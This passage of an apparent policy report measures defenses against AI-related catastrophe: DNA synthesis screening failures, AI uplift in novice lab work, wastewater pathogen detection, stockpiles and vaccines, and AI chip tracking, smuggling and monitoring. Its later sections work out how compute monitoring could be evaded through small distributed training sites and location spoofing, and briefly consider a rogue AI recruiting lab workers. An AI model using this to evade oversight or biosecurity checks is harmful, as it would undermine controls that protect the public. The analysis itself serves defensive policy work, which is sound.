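Performance looked much worse in October 2023, when Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT placed lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. According to an opinion column in DC Journal, the FBI oversaw the test, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt describes getting the material as surprisingly easy.

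If dangerous orders were spread among suppliers in proportion to their sales, then

share of dangerous orders stopped = coverage × performance

With 80% coverage and one success among 13 companies, screening would have stopped about 6% of disguised orders. Because the sample is small, the true success rate could have been as high as 36%, but even then screening would have stopped less than a third of these orders. The result applies only to disguised orders and to the practices of 2023. A buyer would still have had to turn the fragments into a working virus, which takes considerable skill.

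Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by volume or by company. Suppose ten large companies make 80% of the world's DNA and ninety small ones make the rest. If only the large companies screen, coverage is 80% by volume but 10% by company. An attacker needs very little DNA, so the number of companies that don't screen may matter more than how much DNA they make. Neither figure includes DNA that laboratories make themselves on benchtop machines.

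*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software can miss dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned. heise online's *Study* reports that the researchers used open-source AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. Thousands of the variants went undetected. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a patch, after which the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

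The patch shows that defenders can improve performance quickly once they know about a problem. But the 97% figure comes from a test of the software alone, and company staff also have to act on its warnings. The figure applies only to the design methods in the study, and later methods might produce variants that the patched software misses more often. The study may also overstate the danger, because nobody made the proteins to test whether they would still be harmful.

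Better measurement would require suppliers to take the same test. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that screening tools use different algorithms and databases, and that official guidance is ambiguous about what they should flag. Two suppliers could therefore both report catching 99% of dangerous orders while meaning different things by "dangerous". The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) plans to test the whole screening process. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a team that would invent sequences and customers, then place what look like ordinary orders with companies under those customers' names.

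Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, set separate targets for coverage and performance in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. That would be a large improvement on 2023, but more than a quarter of suppliers would still ship the order.

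Monrad and colleagues also want to keep potential attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. This makes public verification harder. A certificate that listed every supplier's score would let outsiders check the result, but it would also help attackers choose a supplier. A project would probably have to publish only totals and let independent inspectors see the rest. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may not last as a defense. They write that technical advances over the past six months have already forced them to change their strategy, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable.

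### The rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes some of the voluntary practice mandatory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified tool has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.

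Two parts of the policy would help with measurement. NIST will test suppliers itself instead of relying on their word, which should produce regular figures on performance. Screeners will also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a failed purchase may lead to an investigation, whereas without such reports an attacker could try the next company.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports further doubts that experts expressed to *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether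 NIST will get enough money for the work. A future president could also revise the policy.

A law would last longer. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 that would require all suppliers of synthetic genes to screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, but Congress has not yet passed either. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to act.

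The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules would have less effect on small companies that sell only in their own country, and a worldwide certificate would have to count those companies too.

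### Whether AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

A lack of skill has been another barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s and still failed to kill anyone with anthrax. Many people worry that AI will replace the years of training that such groups lacked, partly because models now outscore expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, both groups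 attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions on how to do the work.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to give defenders much reassurance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

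Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

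This trial can't settle the question for later models, because some of the obstacles were faults in the models of the time. According to Homeland Security News Wire, an analysis of the participants' conversations by the nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A better model could remove that obstacle even if people's hands-on laboratory skills didn't improve. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and people are getting more practice with it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared.

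The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire their materials. It measured only the chance that people who tried would succeed. If AI persuaded ten times as many people to try, the yearly risk would rise tenfold even if it helped none of them succeed. A certificate would need regular trials with current models, but this trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. A project would have to produce results much faster or leave a large margin for untested models.

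A rogue AI might look for professionals to do the work, so beginners are also the wrong comparison. Sentinel Bio is starting a program on contract research companies and automated laboratories. The share of these companies and laboratories that check their customers would also be a useful indicator.

### How many people are infected before anyone notices

If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how many people are already infected when someone detects the outbreak. Doctors usually notice a new disease because patients fall ill in an unusual way. In the *AI 2027* scenario, though, the pathogens spread through the world's cities before they harm anyone, so doctors would notice too late.

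*Metagenomic sequencing* reads whatever genetic material a sample contains instead of testing for a list of known viruses. Sewage is a convenient sample because it comes from a whole city at once. But almost all the genetic material in it comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments, called reads, to find a few from a rare virus.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, worked out how many. They belonged to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection. In their model, the alarm goes off once the laboratory has seen a certain number of reads from the virus. These accumulate in proportion to the number of people infected so far. Ignoring delays, this gives approximately

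reads needed per week = (K ÷ A) × (1% ÷ c)

Here K is the number of virus reads that triggers the alarm, and c is the share of people infected by the time the alarm goes off. A is the fraction of all reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of people catch it.

Data from one set of samples suggest that when 1% of people have had the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, about one in 4 million reads comes from the virus. If the alarm requires 100 virus reads, a laboratory needs roughly 400 million reads a week to detect the virus by that point, which is 10,000 infections in a city of a million people. (The published estimate is 430 million reads.) Detecting it at 0.01%, or 100 infections in the same city, would take a hundred times as many reads.

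The researchers repeated the calculation with data from three earlier wastewater studies by teams led by Crits-Christoph, Rothman and Spurbeck. The costs are for a single site.

| Source of the data | Reads per week to detect at 1% | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
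| Spurbeck | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The number of reads needed to detect the same virus differs by a factor of about 600. Grimm and colleagues suspect this is due to differences in laboratory methods and in the sewers, such as how much rainwater they carry. A government could sequence the sewage of 500 cities without knowing whether it would notice a new virus at 0.01% or at 5%, so the useful indicator is the measured sensitivity at each site.

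Laboratories can reduce the cost by first separating out the viruses they are looking for. In two of the studies, this made detecting the coronavirus at 0.01% more than 20 times cheaper. But the method works for viruses on a list and may make the system less sensitive to unexpected ones. If a project tested its network only with familiar viruses, its score could improve while its protection against an engineered virus got worse.

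Delay matters too, because the outbreak keeps growing while the sample is in the laboratory:

share infected at the alarm = share infected at sampling × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In March 2026, SecureBio (2026) reported a record low of seven days from collecting a sample to notifying health officials. If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak that had infected 0.01% of people when the sample was collected would have infected 0.04% by the time officials were notified. SecureBio thinks it could eventually cut the delay to three days. That would more than halve the number of people infected by the time of notification, the same gain as more than doubling the amount of sequencing.

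Wastewater sequencing has produced some impressive early results. SecureBio belongs to a network that, according to CIDRAP, sequences wastewater from 30 sites in ten American states every week. It detected a single case of measles in an area with more than a million people, and by March it had detected measles 21 times. Lungfish (2026), another research team's annual report, describes finding measles in the wastewater of two states before doctors reported any cases.

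Such successes don't show how often the network misses something. SecureBio acknowledges that it would need to know how many of its sites had measles cases that it failed to detect. Measles is also a known virus, so the software only has to recognize it. The group's 2024 simulations suggested that about $1.5 million of sequencing a year would typically detect a genetically engineered virus, if it spread into sewage like the coronavirus, once 0.2% of people in the monitored area had been infected. Doctors in Wuhan did better than the simulated system, but only because the coronavirus made people visibly ill. Ten days after scientists had identified it, one early estimate put infections there at 0.02 to 0.06% of the population. An outbreak that began outside the monitored areas could also infect many more people before it reached one of them.

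Somebody then has to act on the alarm. The US government has proposed a program called Biothreat Radar that would detect new pathogens with a 24-hour turnaround. But in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), an interviewee warns that the technology is ahead of what public health departments can manage. A project could test the whole process, from detection to decision, by secretly adding a harmless genetic marker to a city's sewage and counting the days until officials made a decision. It should also record which AI sorts the alarms. SecureBio now has leading AI models review suspicious sequencing reads first, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. This makes sense for public health, but the review would be less trustworthy if the attacker were a copy of the same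 model.

### Masks and clean air

Once an outbreak is detected, people have to avoid infecting one another until a vaccine is available. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) include medical stockpiles among their indicators of how well a country could cope with a biological attack. When they tried the framework on Australia, they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index and concluded that the country might benefit from larger stockpiles. They had trouble finding recent data and had no standard for how much was enough.

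For masks, one can calculate a standard from the time they have to last:

days of protection = usable masks ÷ (essential workers × masks per worker per day)

A country with 10 million essential workers and 300 million disposable masks could protect them for 30 days at one mask each per day. If a vaccine took 100 days, the masks would run out 70 days too early. Giving each worker a reusable respirator with spare filters could protect them for much longer. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find, partly because some governments keep their stockpiles secret, so a project would need the right to inspect them.

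Clean indoor air protects people even when they don't know they are in danger. Filters remove particles from the air, and germicidal ultraviolet lamps inactivate airborne microbes. Newer lamps use far-UVC light, which appears to be much safer for people in the room than conventional germicidal light. In laboratory chambers, these lamps have inactivated nearly all the airborne test microbes within minutes.

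Results in ordinary buildings are less clear. In a randomized trial published in 2025, South Australian care homes had about 9% fewer respiratory infections with germicidal lamps of the older type, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Residents can still infect one another at close range or in rooms without lamps. The trial is a reason for caution about Buterin's guess that better air would cut the spread of disease by a factor of 4, though it doesn't show that lamps would fail in a pandemic, when a government could install them almost everywhere.

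No country seems to count how many of its public rooms have lamps that disinfect the air, and even that count would be a weak indicator because a lamp may be dirty, badly placed or switched off. A 2023 standard from the American engineering society ASHRAE sets how much clean air each person in a room should get during an outbreak, whether from ventilation, filters or lamps. Inspectors could measure the share of schools, hospitals and offices that meet the standard while people are using them.

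### Time to a vaccine

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The fastest comparable case is the first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized the vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. Researchers had given a different Covid-19 vaccine to its first volunteers 65 days after the sequence was published, so most of the time went into trials and manufacturing. About half of the world's population had received a full course of Covid-19 vaccination by early 2022, two years after the sequence was published.

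People can move much faster when a candidate vaccine already exists. In Uganda in 2025, health workers began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after the government declared an outbreak. Earlier researchers had already developed the candidate, and the four days don't include the time needed to authorize it. An engineered pathogen could belong to a group of viruses for which nobody has done that work. Even the Covid-19 vaccines benefited from years of research on related coronaviruses.

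Whether a vaccine in 100 days is fast enough depends on the other defenses. Suppose officials raise the alarm when 0.01% of people are infected. If infections double every week, about 10% of the population will have been infected after 70 days, and a vaccine on day 100 will arrive after most of the damage. If masks and clean air slow the doubling time to 30 days, only about 0.1% will have been infected by day 100. But if the vaccine took 326 days, as it did in 2020, even this slower outbreak would reach about 19%. These figures assume steady growth and leave out the further months needed to vaccinate everyone. A project could therefore accept slower vaccines if it had strong evidence that people could slow an outbreak, but even a record-breaking vaccine program would not make up for empty stockpiles of protective equipment.

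### Whether biology favors attackers

MIRI's team doubts that defense can keep up in biology, and the basic economic argument is strong. A pathogen multiplies without further spending by the attacker, while defenders have to pay for masks, filters and vaccines for billions of people. By Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of costs, an attacker who managed to make a pandemic pathogen would have an enormous advantage.

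The cost of defense is very uncertain. Detecting a virus like the coronavirus at 0.01% in 1,000 cities would cost about $2 billion a year according to the most favorable data in Grimm and colleagues' comparison, and more than $1 trillion according to the least favorable. The lower amount is far less than a pandemic would cost. Slayton argues that one should compare benefits as well as costs, which favors defenders here because governments have a lot to lose and can afford to outspend an attacker many times over.

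The ratio also leaves out how many attackers fail. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but calls the evidence limited and contested. If few attackers can do the laboratory work, biology may favor defenders before a release and attackers after it. A new AI model that gave beginners competent help would weaken the defenders' advantage, possibly within months. Installing air-cleaning equipment in most of the world's schools and hospitals would take years, so a project that waited for evidence of successful beginners would start too late.

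## How much of the world's computing power is monitored

Cleaning the air in the world's schools and hospitals would take years, so defenders would benefit from delaying the AI systems they are preparing for. Governments could try to do this by monitoring computing power. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need buildings, electricity and cooling. Few companies can make these chips. Most of the advanced ones come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Chips are also harder to steal than trained models, because thieves would need trucks to move 10,000 chips but could copy a model in minutes.

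The usual unit for counting them is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers often get only around 40% of that speed in a real training run. The number of chips that a run requires is

chips needed = operations ÷ (10¹⁵ per second × 40% × seconds of training)

A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval only for runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 290,000 H100s over the same period.

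*Coverage* is the number of monitored chips divided by the number that someone could use for dangerous training. Nobody knows either number precisely. "Monitored" is also ambiguous, because an inspector may know where a chip is without knowing who is using it or what it is computing.

### How many chips exist and who has them

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. (A chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two.) In April, Epoch found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the mistake inflated one version of the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents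 (around 5%), which implies a stock of roughly 20 million.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at that rate, it could be near 50 million by the end of 2026. The examples below use 20 million to keep the arithmetic simple.

Epoch AI doesn't count the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It counts Nvidia's data-center chips but not the ones in gaming computers. These omissions matter more if a dangerous training run needs few chips. Nobody would assemble 29,000 gaming computers to train a model secretly, but a few hundred would be easier to hide.

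Most of the known chips belong to a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A project that reached an agreement with five American companies could therefore report high coverage almost immediately, and nearly all the remaining work would be to cover the last few percent.

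Ownership doesn't show who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

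No government or international body seems to publish a count of monitored chips. Perhaps the closest thing is a figure for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers track the location and condition of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of 20 million, or a little over 1% if all of them are newer chips that each count as two or more H100s. Large cloud companies know where their own chips are, but a central project couldn't count that as monitoring unless it could check.

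### Smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can disappear. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have sent them through other countries instead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

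Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares three estimates of the total.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based part of its model on the same work.

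Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, and it separately estimated how many chips Chinese dealers were selling. The alleged cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate a total from these cases, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling gets detected. It used a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of the missing chips and 2.8 million if they had found 10%, before any allowance for false allegations or for chips that never reached China.

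One could in principle estimate the total number of chips from the overlap between two lists of them, as two teams searching the same software can estimate its total number of flaws from how many both teams found. But the reports rarely identify individual chips, so Epoch can't tell how many appear on both lists. A registry with serial numbers would make this estimate possible.

Customs records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

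If China joined a central project, its government could presumably find many of the smuggled chips, since Chinese law doesn't forbid their sale and their owners have less reason to hide them there. The estimates are more worrying as a measure of record-keeping. Epoch's central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, and a government lost track of these chips while it was actively trying to stop the smuggling.

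### What inspectors can see

In a data center, an inspector can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how this can fail. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations.

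Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. He said Nvidia had the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export laws. The chips could be in China or in a warehouse in Malaysia, and a measure of coverage would count them as unmonitored in either case.

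Inspectors with a complete registry of chips could ask to see a random sample instead of examining every chip. By the rule for quiet records, finding all of 3,000 randomly chosen chips would put the missing share below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Out of 20 million chips, about 20,000 could still be missing. To show that fewer than 1,100 were missing, inspectors would have to find every chip in a sample of about 56,000. The registry must be complete because inspectors can't select a chip that isn't on it.

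Remote location checks would be cheaper. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the answer. Signals in fiber-optic cables travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as using response times and other server data.

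The check also has to confirm that the right chip is responding. Otherwise a smuggler could leave one chip in Singapore to respond for a thousand others. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can verify a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which excludes the H100. It also points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a customer can rent the chip from another country. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so the check can't distinguish one that is broken or in storage from one that is training a model offline.

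On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the software, but it gave no deadline. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he has come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### American legislation in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of its main chip bills. The Chip Security Act comes closest to a monitoring system. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips sold abroad and to tell the government if they suspect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to attach parts of the bill to the annual defense bill,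 with support from both parties' House leaders.

The industry's position on whether tracking would work is unclear. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

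Even with full compliance, the bill would not cover most of the world's chips. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) applies to chips that are exported or transferred abroad, and requires the location mechanism before they leave. It would exempt chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, and chips already sold abroad unless they changed hands. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), from the previous month, also accepts periodic site audits or an American company's certification that its chips are all accounted for. A chip that connects to a server every day and one that a company lists in its paperwork once a year could therefore both count as monitored.

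The bill wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out requiring a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before operating. This requirement resembles the weekly signatures that Buterin would accept as an emergency brake.

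Other measures address gaps in the tracking. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips through data centers in other countries, and the department now requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In May the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report smuggling with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes, but the House still had to vote on it. These measures are meant to keep chips away from China. A project concerned with rogue AI would also need to know what American companies were doing with their own chips.

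### Finding every chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's team, describes a possible system that is more complete. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

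The coalition would trace chips already in use by combining sales records, mandatory reports from owners, intelligence work, public information, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because the coalition could register them at the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then have to determine whether each group of chips was running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for them.

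These methods work best on large sites. At the world average implied by The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), each H100-equivalent draws about 0.7 kilowatts. A cluster of 29,000 of these would use about 19 megawatts, as much as 15,000 American homes, and its electricity company would know about it. The site would also have many employees, any of whom might report it. A room with 130 chips would use about 90 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building or a small factory.

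An inspector could check the whole system by subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips manufactured − chips located − chips destroyed

This calculation requires an accurate count of the chips manufactured. If the total is 20 million, a 5% error is a million chips, so Epoch's public figures are not accurate enough. A coalition with access to factory records should have a far more accurate count, at least for recent chips.

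Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it, that inspections could leak secrets, and that delay would let chips and chipmaking ability spread. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, so they deliberately set a cautious limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is below their estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), both of which anyone can already download. It is also a thousandth of Forethought's limit.

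Today the 16-chip rule fits this limit well. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The fit would get worse each year as developers learned to do more with the same number of operations.

### Fewer chips for the same capability

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of AI capability that developers obtain from a given amount of computation. They raise it by improving training methods, the design of models and the data. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

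chips needed = chips needed today ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this to the run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, assuming the world has 20 million H100-equivalents at a constant price of about $31,000 each. The last column gives the coverage that would leave too few unmonitored chips worldwide for even one such run.

| When | Chips needed | Cost to buy them | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 | $900 million | 99.86% |
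| In three years, if efficiency triples each year | 1,100 | $34 million | 99.995% |
| In three years, if it grows sixfold each year | 130 | $4 million | 99.9993% |

Coverage of 95% would leave a million chips unmonitored. An organization that controlled all of them could carry out 34 of these runs at once today. In three years, it could carry out about 930 at threefold growth a year, or more than 7,000 at sixfold. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the MIRI team's agreement, would be enough for one such run after about seven years at threefold growth or a little over four at sixfold.

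Estimates of the growth rate differ. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that range, the number of chips needed after three years could be anywhere from about 200 to 4,900. Epoch researchers who later used benchmark scores instead got higher estimates, but considered them broadly consistent with the earlier ones.

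There is also evidence that small developers gain less. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the improvements since 2012 to particular inventions. Their tests on small models could account for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the earlier study implied. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone with 130 chips might therefore benefit much less from the next few years of progress than the table assumes. But AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress, which worries Scher and colleagues.

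Their response is to restrict research on better algorithms as well as the use of chips, which they compare with existing restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons. Restricting research would slow the decline in the number of chips needed for a dangerous run, but inspectors would find it much harder to verify than limits on chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. A central project that lifted the research restriction at the handover would also have to recalculate how many chips were enough for a dangerous run, since algorithms would probably start to improve faster.

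The table leaves out the computing used for experiments before a final training run. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. A developer working in secret who had to discover new methods would need far more than 29,000 chips, or much more than 100 days. But a developer trying only to match a three-year-old model could copy published methods and skip most of the experiments. So the table is a better guide to how fast others can catch up than to how fast someone could secretly take the lead.

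### Training at many small sites

A developer who wants to avoid attention could also divide the chips among many buildings. This used to be impractical because chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, and connections between cities are much slower than the cables within a data center. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains on its own for a while before the groups combine their results. In a test with eight groups, the model learned as well as one trained conventionally, even though the groups communicated 500 times less.

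The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, estimated from the size of the model and its training data. That is six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Each site could be a single computer with eight H100s, half the number they would let anyone keep unmonitored.

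A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take more than 1,600 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. To do that run under the 16-chip rule, a developer would need about 1,800 sites today. If each site had a 1% chance of discovery during the run, the chance that all of them escaped notice would be about one in 70 million. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the developer would need only 67 sites after three years, and the chance of escaping notice would be 51%. At sixfold growth, the developer would need 9 sites, and the chance would be 91%. These estimates treat discoveries as independent, but someone who found one site might trace its connections to the rest, which would make hiding harder. Distributed training is therefore a modest problem for monitoring at first and a serious one later, when it combines with better algorithms.

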